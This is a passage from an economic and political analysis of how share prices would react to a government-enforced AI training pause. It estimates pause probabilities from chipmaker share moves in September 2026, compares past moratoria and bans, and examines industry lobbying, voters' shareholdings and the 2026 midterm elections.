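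Two share prices are enough to estimate how much each possibility contributed, given some assumptions. Suppose a mild slowdown would cost Nvidia 10 percent of its value and raise Microsoft's by 5 percent, since Microsoft would spend less on data centres. An enforced pause would cost them McCluskey's 56 and 34 percent. If *a* is the rise in the probability of a mild slowdown and *b* the rise in the probability of an enforced pause, then

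Nvidia: 0.10*a* + 0.56*b* = 0.034

Microsoft: 0.05*a* − 0.34*b* = 0.016

The solution is *a* = 33 points and *b* = 0.2 points, so investors could have come to think a mild slowdown much more likely while barely changing their estimate for an enforced pause. The 10 and 5 percent are guesses, but other reasonable values also leave *b* small. For example, *b* rises to 2 points if a mild slowdown would lower Nvidia's shares by only 5 percent. If McCluskey's figure for chipmakers is about right, the 6-point estimate is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a best guess.

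If he overstates their losses, the limit is too low. For example, a pause that would cut Nvidia's value by 30 percent would have to become 11 percentage points more likely to explain the same fall. His 56 percent may well be too high for September 2026, since it assumes investors expect the explosive growth of his 2028 scenario.

Doubts about enforcement also raise the estimated probability of a pause order, but not of a pause that actually stops training. Suppose investors thought that governments would succeed in enforcing a pause only half the time, and that a failed pause would cost chipmakers nothing. An order would then lower Nvidia's value by 28 percent on average, so a 3.4 percent fall would imply that an order had become 12 points more likely. The probability of a pause that actually stopped training would still have risen by only 6 points. Investors had good reasons to doubt enforcement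 in September. Amodei himself wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed.

### Other news, old and new

Investors had other worries that Monday. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5 percent. Brent crude oil rose above $108 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline during the fighting in the Middle East, then settled at $105.68. Traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates on Wednesday.

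The gap between how the chipmakers' shares and their customers' shares moved is stronger evidence of a response to the executives than the chipmakers' losses alone. A small rise in interest rates could have caused a fall as large as Nvidia's 3.4 percent. In the earlier example of the $100 share, raising the discount rate from 10 to 10.14 percent lowers the price by that much. But higher rates should also have hurt Alphabet and Microsoft, and higher oil prices don't explain why investors would sell Nvidia and buy Meta.

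Some of the market's response probably came before Monday. During the previous week, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. Altman had also told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other labs. *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported this on Friday, a full trading day before the sell-off. If these events had already raised the probability of a slowdown by 3 points, Monday's fall would not include the market's response to that increase. Saturday's news was surprising mainly because all four companies agreed, and because Musk was among them.

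### What a prediction market could add

Prediction-market contracts pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. A $1 contract priced at 4 cents implies a probability of roughly 4 percent. If a contract on a government-enforced halt to AI training had risen from 4 cents on Friday to 10 cents on Monday, that rise would have matched the estimate from Nvidia's shares without relying on a guess about chipmakers' losses.

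Such a price could also show that the estimate was wrong. A share can't lose more than 100 percent of its value, so fear of an enforced pause can explain a 3.4 percent fall only if the probability of a pause rises by at least 3.4 points. If the contract had gained 1 cent, something other than that fear must have caused most of the fall.

The comparison would need some care, because a contract only covers a pause before its end date, while a share price reflects the chance of a pause at any time. Investors might think a pause before the end of 2027 had become only 1 percentage point more likely and a pause at any time 6 points more likely, in which case the two prices would correctly imply different changes. A contract that paid out on any new law to slow AI would also cost more than one that paid out only if governments stopped training. In a market with few traders, one person with a strong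 opinion could move the price by several cents.

### Would the hyperscalers really lose a third of their value?

Assuming the probability of an enforced pause rose by 6 percentage points on 14 September, hyperscalers' shares should have fallen by about 2 percent if a pause would cut their value by 34 percent, and by 0.6 percent if it would cut their value by only 10 percent. Three of the four hyperscalers in Roytburg's report rose instead. The same rise in probability would explain Microsoft's gain only if a pause increased the company's value by 27 percent.

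That is hard to believe, and the gains fit better with the milder slowdown the executives had described. Luria and Ives both give reasons for hyperscalers' shares to rise in a slowdown, but only Luria's, that hyperscalers could stop building data centres, would still apply in an enforced pause. Ives's reason, that they could catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, depends on those two slowing down while everyone else is free to continue, and a government order would bind Meta and Google too.

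A pause would also do harm that a voluntary slowdown might not. Luria assumed that revenue from existing data centres would keep growing, but a ban on training could leave some AI labs unable to pay hyperscalers for the capacity they had ordered. The morning fall in Amazon's shares shows that investors did not expect every hyperscaler to benefit even from a slowdown.

McCluskey's 34 percent loss for hyperscalers still looks somewhat high, because investors clearly value the freedom to spend less. If hyperscalers lost 10 percent instead, the immediate fall in his version of the S&P 500 would shrink from 27.8 percent to about 20.5 percent. One day's trading on a different proposal isn't enough to tell which figure is closer.

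### The recovery within a week

ABC News said the market had "barely blinked" by Friday 18 September, though it was describing the whole year and not just that week. Ivan Feinseth, an analyst it interviewed, thought new rules could curtail AI's growth but was trying to distinguish "between a concern and a catastrophe".

On Monday 21 September the Nasdaq rose 2.26 percent to a record close of 27,122, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026). That was 3 percent higher than on the Friday before Amodei's essay. Chip shares led the gains, with Intel up 12.2 percent. Venema (2026), in *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*, attributed the rise in Intel, AMD and the chip designer Arm to optimism about Meta's new AI agent, Muse.

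The recovery doesn't prove that investors had stopped worrying about a slowdown, because bond yields and oil prices fell that day, which would have lifted shares anyway. But one new product from Meta would have been a poor reason to pay record prices for chip suppliers' shares if investors had expected governments to stop AI training soon.

### Larger falls without a pause

Chip shares have fallen much further on other news. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, or roughly $600 billion, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched one of OpenAI's best on several tests. DeepSeek said it had developed the model in two months for less than $6 million, as McKenna (2025) reported in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*. Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips than expected. Broadcom fell more than 19 percent that day and TSMC's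 American-listed shares more than 15 percent. The power company Vistra, whose shares had risen sharply on expected demand from data centres, fell more than 25 percent.

Nvidia's fall was five times as large as the one in September 2026. DeepSeek had released a working model that anyone could try, whereas the executives had only stated an intention, which the president opposed. The DeepSeek episode also gives some support to the idea that a real pause would hit chipmakers hard. Nvidia lost a sixth of its value merely because investors had begun to doubt how many chips AI would need, and a pause would certainly reduce orders for training chips.

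The semiconductor index fell by a similar amount in October 2026, losing 15.7 percent over eight trading days in its longest losing streak since 2008. Reuters' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) mentions worries about higher interest rates and the cost of financing AI infrastructure. An analyst who wrongly blamed this decline on fear of a pause would calculate that a pause had become 28 percentage points more likely. Because the formula gives an answer for any fall in chip shares, an analyst first has to establish the cause from news reports and the pattern across companies.

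The Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, after the midterm elections, almost ten times its loss on 14 September. This fall is only a partial guide to how much more likely investors thought a pause had become. If an enforced pause would cut the Nasdaq by 40 percent, the fall would imply that a pause had become about 14 percentage points more likely. But investors were worried about limits on data centre construction, which would reduce orders for chips while still letting companies train new models in the data centres they already had.

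The timing of the fall and the financing troubles of smaller AI firms also make the link less certain. Americans had voted on 3 November, so investors had already had a full day of trading to respond to the early results. Trump, who would remain president until January 2029, could also veto any law the new Congress passed. Still, the fall is the largest that news reports have tied to AI policy, and it suggests that investors take a change in Congress more seriously than a promise from the companies.

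## Earlier moratoria, bans and policy reversals

No government has yet ordered an AI pause, but governments have halted other profitable businesses, some for a few months and some permanently. Each time, investors had to guess how long the order would last. Share prices show their reactions clearly in five cases: Germany's nuclear shutdown in 2011, the American ban on deepwater drilling in 2010, China's ban on for-profit tutoring in 2021, and, in April 2025, the American tariffs on most of the world and the American block on sales of an Nvidia chip to China.

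### How an event study works

The rough adjustment to Nvidia's fall in September 2026 was a simple version of an event study. In full, the calculation is

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

Here *β* is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent, and *α* is its usual daily return when the market is flat. The researcher estimates both from a period before the news. If the market falls 2 percent in a day, a share with an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.2 would be expected to fall 2.4 percent. If it falls 6 percent instead, its abnormal return is −3.6 percent. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return, which includes the effect of trades by investors who were slower to respond.

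The result measures the announcement effect only if the news surprised investors and nothing else important happened at the same time. The adjustment also removes too much when the announcement itself moves the whole market, which is a minor problem for a few power companies but would be a major one for AI. In McCluskey's median case, the S&P 500 falls 27.8 percent at once and the hyperscalers fall 34 percent. If the hyperscalers had a *β* of 1.2, the formula would count 33.4 points of their fall as market movement and leave an abnormal loss of less than 1 percent.

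### Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium

On Friday 11 March 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. At 4:05 p.m. the following Monday, Germany announced a three-month moratorium. The government closed seven of the country's 17 reactors for safety checks and suspended a law, in force since December, that extended the reactors' operating lives by an average of 12 years.

Betzer, Doumet and Rinne (2011), in *How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth*, studied the three listed companies that ran German reactors: E.ON, RWE and EnBW. Their average abnormal return was −3.3 percent on the Monday and −1.5 percent on the Tuesday. After 20 trading days the cumulative loss was still 3.5 percent. The companies lost €4.4 billion of market value on the Monday, before adjusting for the wider market. Shares in German renewable energy companies rose 11 percent that day and 18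 percent over the 20 days. The renewable companies were much smaller, but after 20 days their gain of €1.9 billion nearly matched the utilities' remaining loss of €2.1 billion.

The utilities' losses were modest partly because most reactors kept running and nuclear power was only part of their business. Nuclear made up about 14 percent of the electricity RWE generated in 2010. E.ON and RWE also still assumed that the closed reactors would restart after the moratorium, as an analyst at DZ Bank pointed out in Reuters' *Analyst View* (2011).

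The reactors never restarted. On 30 May the governing parties agreed to close all 17 of the country's reactors by 2022, and parliament passed the law a month later. RWE had stopped its two reactors at Biblis for what was meant to be three months, but the new law banned it from restarting them, according to World Nuclear News' *Utility hit by upheaval in nuclear policy*.

*The Financial Impact of the Fukushima Reactor Meltdown on the Stock Returns*, a master's thesis by Schug (2018), estimates that the three companies lost €4.76 billion around the first announcement (11 to 15 March) and €2.18 billion around the second (30 May), so 69 percent of the total came in March. But Schug calculated the two figures differently. For March, he compared each share's return with its own average, reasoning that the tsunami had pulled down the whole German market. For May, he subtracted the market's movement.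 RWE's March loss was 7.7 percent by the first method and 3.5 percent by the second.

If we use the second method for both dates, RWE lost about €0.89 billion in March and €0.66 billion in May, which lowers March's share of the total loss from 75 to 57 percent. If the March loss came entirely from the risk that the halt would become permanent, and the May announcement made a permanent closure certain, the mixture formula implies that investors had put the chance of a permanent closure at about 57 percent.

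That figure is rough because the March loss also reflects fear of accidents and of stricter safety rules, and the government announced the moratorium less than an hour and a half before the Frankfurt market closed. In May, investors were also reacting to the unwelcome surprise that the government would keep a tax on nuclear fuel, worth €2.3 billion a year, which some had hoped it would scrap. An analyst at the bank LBBW told Reuters that a 2022 exit was in line with what the market expected.

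RWE's shares also fell outside the days Schug studied. DW, a German broadcaster, reported that by one Friday in June they had dropped more than €4 since mid-May, to €38.87. That is a fall of at least 9 percent, while the abnormal loss around 30 May was 3 percent. Some of the difference may have had nothing to do with nuclear power, but investors had probably also been adjusting gradually as the politics became clearer.

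The second announcement also met some skepticism. A trader at ETX Capital told Reuters that 11 years was a long time and wondered whether the exit would really take place. The last reactors closed in April 2023, a few months later than planned.

### What the German utilities got back

In 2011 E.ON put its losses in the billions of euros and expected "due compensation", according to World Nuclear News' *Germany hastens first reactor closures*. The companies sued, in some cases over the moratorium alone. RWE sued the state of Hesse for about €230 million over the three-month moratorium at Biblis, according to NERA, a consultancy that worked for Hesse in the case.

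The German government settled in March 2021, ten years after the nuclear moratorium. It agreed to pay €1.43 billion to Vattenfall, €880 million to RWE, €80 million to EnBW and €42.5 million to E.ON, according to NucNet's *Government agrees nuclear phaseout compensation with energy companies* (2021). The money covered electricity the companies could no longer generate and investments the exit had made worthless, DW's *Germany agrees on nuclear energy company payout* reports. In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits over the exit, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*.

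More than half the money went to Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns. The three listed companies received about €1 billion, or 14 percent of the €6.94 billion that Schug estimates their shareholders lost. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the payment was worth about €0.5 billion in 2011, or 7 percent of the loss. E.ON received about 1 percent of its shareholders' estimated loss, before discounting.

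If a government promised compensation during an AI pause or a dismantling programme, investors would need to know the amount and the payment date before the promise could do much to support share prices.

### The 2010 ban on deepwater drilling

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. On 27 May President Obama announced a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. It halted work on 33 rigs, according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, an account by the commission that investigated the spill.

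By late the next morning, an index of oil-service companies was down 4.8 percent and Halliburton was down 7.5 percent, according to RTTNews' *Oil Service Stocks Drop As U.S. Extends Oil Drilling Moratorium*. Some of the index's fall reversed a gain from the day before.

In *The Oil Industry's Stock Price Responses to Events Surrounding the Deepwater Horizon*, Hunsader, Javine and Dickens (2012) used an event study that also adjusted for the oil price. They report losses of 2.1 percent for drilling companies and 3.3 percent for equipment makers over the three days around the announcement. They treat these figures as totals, but their equation estimates an average daily effect, so the true totals may be closer to 6 and 10 percent. BP also failed to plug the well that weekend, which gave investors another reason to sell.

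The losses look large for a six-month delay. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a steady business that misses six months of profits loses about 3.4 percent of its value. A driller with half its business in the Gulf would lose 1.7 percent, and many had much less there. According to Oil and Gas Investor, a trade magazine, nearly 15 percent of the world's offshore rigs were in the American part of the Gulf. Investors probably expected the ban to last longer than six months, or expected expensive new rules to follow.

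A federal judge lifted the moratorium on 22 June, but Hunsader and colleagues found no significant gain in the shares of drillers or equipment makers. They suggest that investors expected the government to appeal. It did, and on 12 July it issued a second moratorium. Equipment makers lost a further 1.1 percent by the study's measure, but drillers had no measurable loss, presumably because investors had never expected the judge's ruling to last.

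The government lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early, but it approved no deepwater permit until 28 February 2011. For a company waiting to drill a new well, the halt therefore lasted about twice as long as the official ban. Seahawk Drilling, a Houston company, filed for bankruptcy that February and blamed slow permits. Similarly, in McCluskey's model of an AI pause, the rules that follow the pause cause most of the companies' lost revenue.

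Oil producers did better than the companies that served them. In *The BP Oil Spill*, Heflin and Wallace followed 29 oil and gas companies with operations in deep American waters for 71 trading days after the explosion, to 30 July. The companies' shares fell in the first days of the spill, but the study found no significant loss over the whole period, which includes the first two months of the moratorium. Producers could still extract and sell their oil later, whereas rig owners could not recover the rent for idle days. In a short pause, AI companies could likewise do better than their suppliers. However, gains and losses over 71 days are hard to attribute to any one cause, so the study could have missed a small loss from the moratorium.

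Sabet, Cam and Heaney (2012), by contrast, found that the moratorium hurt a range of oil and gas companies beyond BP and its contractors. The two results are compatible if the shares fell when the moratorium was announced and recovered as investors grew more confident that drilling would resume.

### China's ban on for-profit tutoring

In July 2021 China told companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits. It also barred them from raising money on the stock market and from teaching these subjects at weekends or in school holidays. The government wanted to reduce pupils' workload and make it cheaper to raise a child. The rules had no end date, and no court was likely to overturn them.

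A draft reached investors on Friday 23 July, a day before the official publication. In New York that day, shares in TAL Education fell 71 percent, Gaotu 63 percent and New Oriental 54 percent. On Monday TAL fell another 27 percent and New Oriental another 34 percent, bringing their two-day losses to 79 and 70 percent. These figures are not adjusted for market movements, as they would be in an event study, but ordinary market movements could explain only a small part of the losses.

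Even these figures leave out what investors had already priced in. TAL's shares had traded above $90 in February but were down to about $20.50 the day before the leak, after months of reports that a crackdown was coming. Other Chinese technology shares had also fallen, so the expected crackdown doesn't explain the whole decline. But if it explains even half, investors lost more from the reports than from the ban.

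Investors who expected the ban to last were right. In January 2022 New Oriental's founder said that the company had dismissed 60,000 people and that its revenue had fallen by 80 percent. The company then moved into other kinds of classes and selling farm produce by livestream. By early 2024, with the ban still in place, its shares were above their price on the eve of the leak but at only about half their 2021 peak.

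Calculations based on expected reversibility leave out this kind of recovery because they are done as if a company earns nothing from the banned business until the ban ends and does nothing else in the meantime. Some AI companies could also change direction. A chip designer could sell more processors for games or cars, but a laboratory that exists to build frontier models would have fewer options.

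### The tariffs of April 2025

After markets closed on Wednesday 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The S&P 500 fell 4.8 percent on Thursday and 6 percent on Friday, and by the following Tuesday it had lost 12.1 percent in total. On 9 April Trump suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days, and the index rose 9.5 percent, one of its largest one-day gains ever.

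That day's rise recovered 69 percent of the loss. The index fell 3.5 percent the next day, which reduced the recovery to about 41 percent. Trump had kept a 10 percent tariff on most countries and raised the rate on China above 100 percent, so investors had good reason not to return to the old prices at once. By 2 May the index was above its level before the announcement.

On the morning of Monday 7 April, a false report spread that Trump was considering a 90-day suspension of the tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 went from a loss of almost 5 percent to a gain of more than 3 percent, and it fell back once the White House denied the story. The tariffs and companies' profits had not changed, only investors' estimate of how long the tariffs would last. The swing of roughly 8 percent is therefore an unusually clean measure of what a reversal was worth to the market.

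The episode also weakens one argument from the LessWrong exchange. The last person to reply assumed that the fall would be limited because investors would see a large chance of a pause ending almost at once. A president can lift a tariff in an afternoon, and nobody has to rebuild anything afterwards, but investors still cut the value of American companies by an eighth because they doubted he would.

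### Nvidia's H20 chips

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip, to be just weak enough to sell in China under US export rules. After markets closed on 15 April 2025, it disclosed that the US government would now require a licence for these sales indefinitely. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. Its shares fell 6.9 percent the next day.

The S&P 500 fell 2.2 percent that day. If Nvidia usually moves twice as much as the index, its abnormal loss in an event study would be only 2.5 percent. That is probably too low, because the shares had already dropped about 6 percent in late trading on the evening of the announcement, before most of the market's fall.

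In July the government reversed the block after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied it. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes his lobbying. Nvidia's shares rose 4 percent on 15 July, while the S&P 500 fell slightly, but recovering the whole April loss would have taken a gain of 7.4 percent. Either investors had already expected the block to end, or they doubted that Nvidia would regain all of its Chinese sales.

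Doubts that sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China would recover proved justified. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that America wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to its technology. According to Phenomenal World, this angered Chinese officials so much that they told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether. The American government had lifted its restriction, but the sales also needed China's consent. After an AI pause, a chipmaker might likewise be free to sell again but find that one of its largest markets had closed.

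Nvidia's share price rose 46 percent between April and July, while the block was in place. Investors cared far more about demand from the rest of the world than about the lost sales in China, which had provided 13 percent of the company's revenue in its previous financial year.

### Did investors lose more from measures they expected to last?

| Measure | Official length | What happened | Initial fall | Gain on reversal |
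|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear moratorium | Three months | Became permanent | 3.3% on the day, after adjusting for the market | No reversal |
| US drilling moratorium | Six months | Ended after four and a half | 2.1% for drillers, or perhaps 6% | None when a court lifted it |
| Chinese tutoring ban | No end date | Stayed in force | 71% for TAL on the first day | No reversal |
| US tariffs | No end date | Mostly suspended within a week of taking effect | 12.1% for the S&P 500 in four days | 9.5% in a day |
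| H20 licence rule | Indefinite | Reversed after three months | 6.9% for Nvidia | 4% in a day |

The largest fall by far followed the tutoring ban, the measure that investors had most reason to think permanent. But the ban also took away most of TAL's business, while nuclear power was a small part of RWE's. TAL's shareholders lost around four-fifths of their investment in two days, while RWE lost about 6.5 percent of its value over the two German announcements. If all RWE's electricity had been equally profitable, the immediate closure of every reactor would have cost it at most 14 percent of its value, so its actual loss was nearly half the maximum. Adjusting for the size of the banned business therefore reduces the gap between the two companies' losses from twelvefold to about twofold. Some of the remaining gap exists because Germany let more than half of its reactors keep running and closed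 them gradually over the next decade or so.

Betzer and colleagues found that Swiss utilities' shares lost 16 percent over the same 20 trading days, more than four times as much as the German companies' shares. Yet Switzerland had closed no reactors and had only stopped plans for three new ones and ordered safety checks. With so few companies in each country, one piece of unrelated news can distort the average, so comparisons between countries can't reliably show how much a measure's length matters to investors.

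Changes within a single case are better evidence, because the companies and the measure stay the same while the measure's expected length changes. These changes support the reversibility argument. The S&P 500 jumped on the false report and again on the real suspension, and Nvidia's shares rose when the government promised licences. The American drillers' shares are also consistent with the argument, since they didn't react to a reversal that investors didn't expect to last.

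The announced length of these measures was a poor guide to how long they lasted. Germany's three-month halt became permanent, while America's indefinite licence rule ended after three months. If governments announced a two-year AI pause, investors would therefore probably pay less attention to the announced end date than to who could extend the pause and whether voters supported it.

### How an AI pause would differ

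E.ON, RWE and EnBW were together worth €83 billion before the moratorium, while AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500. An investor who sold RWE in 2011 could buy almost anything else, and the sale would have had little effect on other companies' lenders or on the economy. Of the five measures, only the tariffs affected the whole market. They raised costs for thousands of companies, whereas an AI pause would remove the main source of growth for a few dozen very large ones.

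Four of the measures also applied only to one country or to sales in one country, so companies could avoid them or foreign rivals could benefit. Shares in Austrian power companies rose almost 16 percent in the 20 trading days after the German announcement, because investors expected electricity prices to rise. Rig owners could tow their rigs out of the Gulf, although only two of the affected deepwater rigs left. If the United States and China enforced a pause worldwide, AI companies could not escape it by moving abroad. Fewer competitors would gain from their losses, so the market as a whole would bear more of the loss. But no company would have to fear that a foreign rival was using the pause to overtake it.

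No government destroyed an industry's equipment in any of the five cases. Germany's reactors were intact when they closed, the drilling rigs were still afloat, and TSMC could have made more H20 chips within months. If dismantling AI compute would take 10 to 20 years to undo, investors might gain little from a repeal, but none of the five cases provides price data that could confirm this. The drilling ban is the closest comparison because companies still had to wait for permits after the government lifted it, but they waited less than five months.

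## Industry opposition and investors' losses as political barriers

In the July 2026 LessWrong exchange, the proposer argued that the market crash on the day of the announcement and the industry's outcry would be among the main political barriers to starting either Plan A or compute dismantling. They expected each barrier to be about as large for one measure as for the other.

Industry opposition and investors' losses would block a pause or the dismantling of AI compute only if the companies that stand to lose are better organised than the people who would benefit, enough voters own shares to care about a crash, and the industry has enough influence over Congress or the president to stop a measure that voters want. In 2026 the president supported the industry, but its heavy spending on the midterm elections achieved little.

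### Large losses for a few companies

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why a small group can often defeat a much larger one. Suppose a rule costs ten companies $1 billion each and is worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The public gains $30 billion and the companies lose only $10 billion. But each company has good reason to spend millions on lobbyists, while hardly anyone would take a day off work to defend $100.

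An AI pause fits this pattern in some ways. By McCluskey's estimates, AI companies would lose $15.8 trillion of market value on the first day, most of it at a few dozen firms. The public would face a lower risk of catastrophe, but nobody could observe that reduction even if the pause worked.

Governments have overcome industry opposition before. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut production of CFCs, the refrigerants and aerosol gases that were destroying the ozone layer. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher, who has helped to draft a treaty against superintelligence, uses the protocol as a precedent but warns that AI is a much bigger business. He puts the CFC market at the time of the protocol at about $10 billion, and the value of Nvidia's shares alone at $4 trillion.

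Nvidia's market value is 400 times the $10 billion CFC market, but the $10 billion is one year's sales, whereas market value reflects all the future profits investors expect. Nvidia's sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025 were $130.5 billion, which is 13 times the CFC market, or about five times after adjusting for the near tripling of prices since 1987. Scher's rough guess for the whole industry is one and a half orders of magnitude, or about thirty times, which is more reasonable than 400.

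Size may also matter less than what the companies could sell instead. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, made only about 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell their replacements. It came out in favour of international limits in 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol. An AI lab has no safer product it could sell at the same profit, apart from the models it has already released.

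Scher argues that AI should be easier to stop in one respect, because a country that builds uncontrolled superintelligence endangers itself as well as its rivals. A company that builds it also endangers itself and its shareholders. They would have a much stronger interest in stopping than DuPont did, but only if they believed in the danger, and Scher concedes that many people don't yet.

The people who want limits on AI are also better organised than Olson's theory would predict. On 16 September 2026, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). It asked for mandatory audits and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. But these measures would cost investors far less than a pause.

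### How many voters own shares

In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, 58 percent of American families owned shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts. About a third of families in the lower half of the income distribution owned shares, compared with more than nine in ten in the top tenth. About 54 percent of families had a retirement account, and the median balance among those families was $87,000.

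If a family with that balance kept 60 percent of it in an S&P 500 fund, a fall of 27.8 percent, McCluskey's median estimate, would leave the family about $14,500 poorer on paper. A year later, with the index still down 17.6 percent, the loss would be about $9,200. A family close to retirement would notice either amount. The 42 percent of families without shares would lose nothing directly.

Outside workplace pensions, the wealthiest tenth of households own nearly 90 percent of household-held shares, so a crash would threaten the average voter less than headlines suggest. But richer and older people vote at higher rates and give more to campaigns.

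Voters might also weigh the loss to their savings against the risk to their jobs. For someone who earns $60,000 a year, a $14,500 loss is about 24 percent of a year's pay, so a pause would leave that worker better off if it lowered the risk of losing a year's pay to AI by more than 24 percentage points. Using the loss after one year, the threshold falls to 15 points. Few workers face a risk that large within two years, but many may fear that they do.

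*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a poll by *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. Some of that support would probably disappear if retirement accounts lost a sixth of their value in a day, because people would see the crash within hours but nobody would know whose job the pause had saved.

### What the industry spends in Washington

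AI companies began lobbying on a larger scale in 2025. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Meta spent $5.8 million, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, apparently in the third quarter of that year. Nvidia had spent $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier.

These sums are tiny compared with what the companies could lose. If a pause would cost AI shareholders $15.8 trillion, then lowering its probability by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth about $1.6 billion to them. The companies don't spend nearly that much, partly because each one would bear the whole cost of its lobbying while its rivals shared the benefit. They may also have thought a pause too unlikely to be worth fighting. If Congress came close to ordering one, they could easily spend a hundred times what they spend now.

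The larger sums went into the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. The biggest on the industry's side was Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors.

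*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million in spending by super PACs that want stronger safeguards or oppose the AI industry's political power, compared with $27.9 million by those that favour light regulation. Much of the larger sum also came from the AI industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, a network that supports binding rules for AI labs. Its donations are good evidence that an AI company can support regulation, but poor evidence that it would support a halt, since McCluskey estimates that frontier labs like Anthropic would lose 69 percent of their value in a pause.

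### The November 2026 midterms

Leading the Future's election spending achieved little. Its largest spending on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future also lost the other two competitive general-election races it entered, by Gage's count. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

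The Leading the Future network did get one result it wanted in June, when Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a primary there. The network spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who lost even though Public First spent about $15 million to help him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

The November results followed party more than AI policy, so they do not amount to a vote for a pause. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the industry-backed candidates who lost were Republicans. Public First backed candidates from both parties who favoured safety rules, and its Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. If voters had chosen on AI policy, those Republicans should have done better. All 11 candidates targeted by groups campaigning against AI money lost, but Gage warns that nearly all of them were Republicans too, in a year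 when Republicans lost almost everywhere.

Local votes on data centres are clearer evidence, because the ballot papers named no parties. Voters in ten states voted against data centres in 40 of 41 measures. *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports an earlier Annenberg Public Policy Center poll in which 61 percent of Americans, and 54 percent of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community. The votes suggest that people are willing to turn down AI investment near their homes, though a voter can dislike the noise and the electricity bills without wanting to stop AI research.

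In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, since a voter can call several issues major and still vote for their usual party.

The defeats may matter most for what members of Congress expect. An industry's super PAC can influence lawmakers without spending anything in their districts, if they fear that it might. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, makes this point about the cryptocurrency industry, whose groups spent about half their money on losing candidates in 2026. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of AI groups as well. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it will be back in 2028.

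### The argument that AI is the economy

The industry's public argument is about the economy as a whole rather than its own profits. In May 2026 the investor David Sacks, who had stepped down as President Trump's AI adviser in March, wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He said AI had accounted for 75 percent of economic growth in the first quarter.

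Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, reports that the economy grew at a rate of 2 percent and that investment in computers, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points. But those categories include a lot of spending unrelated to AI. Consumer spending contributed another 1.08 points, bringing the sum to 2.6, which exceeds total growth because other items, such as imports, count against it. Since America imports many of its AI chips, AI's net contribution was less than 75 percent of growth. The bank ING's later estimate of about a third is probably more accurate.

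Even if Sacks had the share right, "halting the economy" is an exaggeration, because growth is only the change in the economy's size. If AI investment stopped rising and everything else stayed the same, the economy would still have grown by about 0.5 percent. It would shrink if AI investment fell sharply, as it might in a long pause, and a stock market crash would make people spend less. A recession is therefore a real possibility, and voters usually punish governments for recessions.

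Trump made similar claims in September, after AI executives called for a slowdown. He told Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose" and argued that China would be the main winner. On 19 September he predicted that AI could one day make up a quarter of the American economy. He also promised that his government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*).

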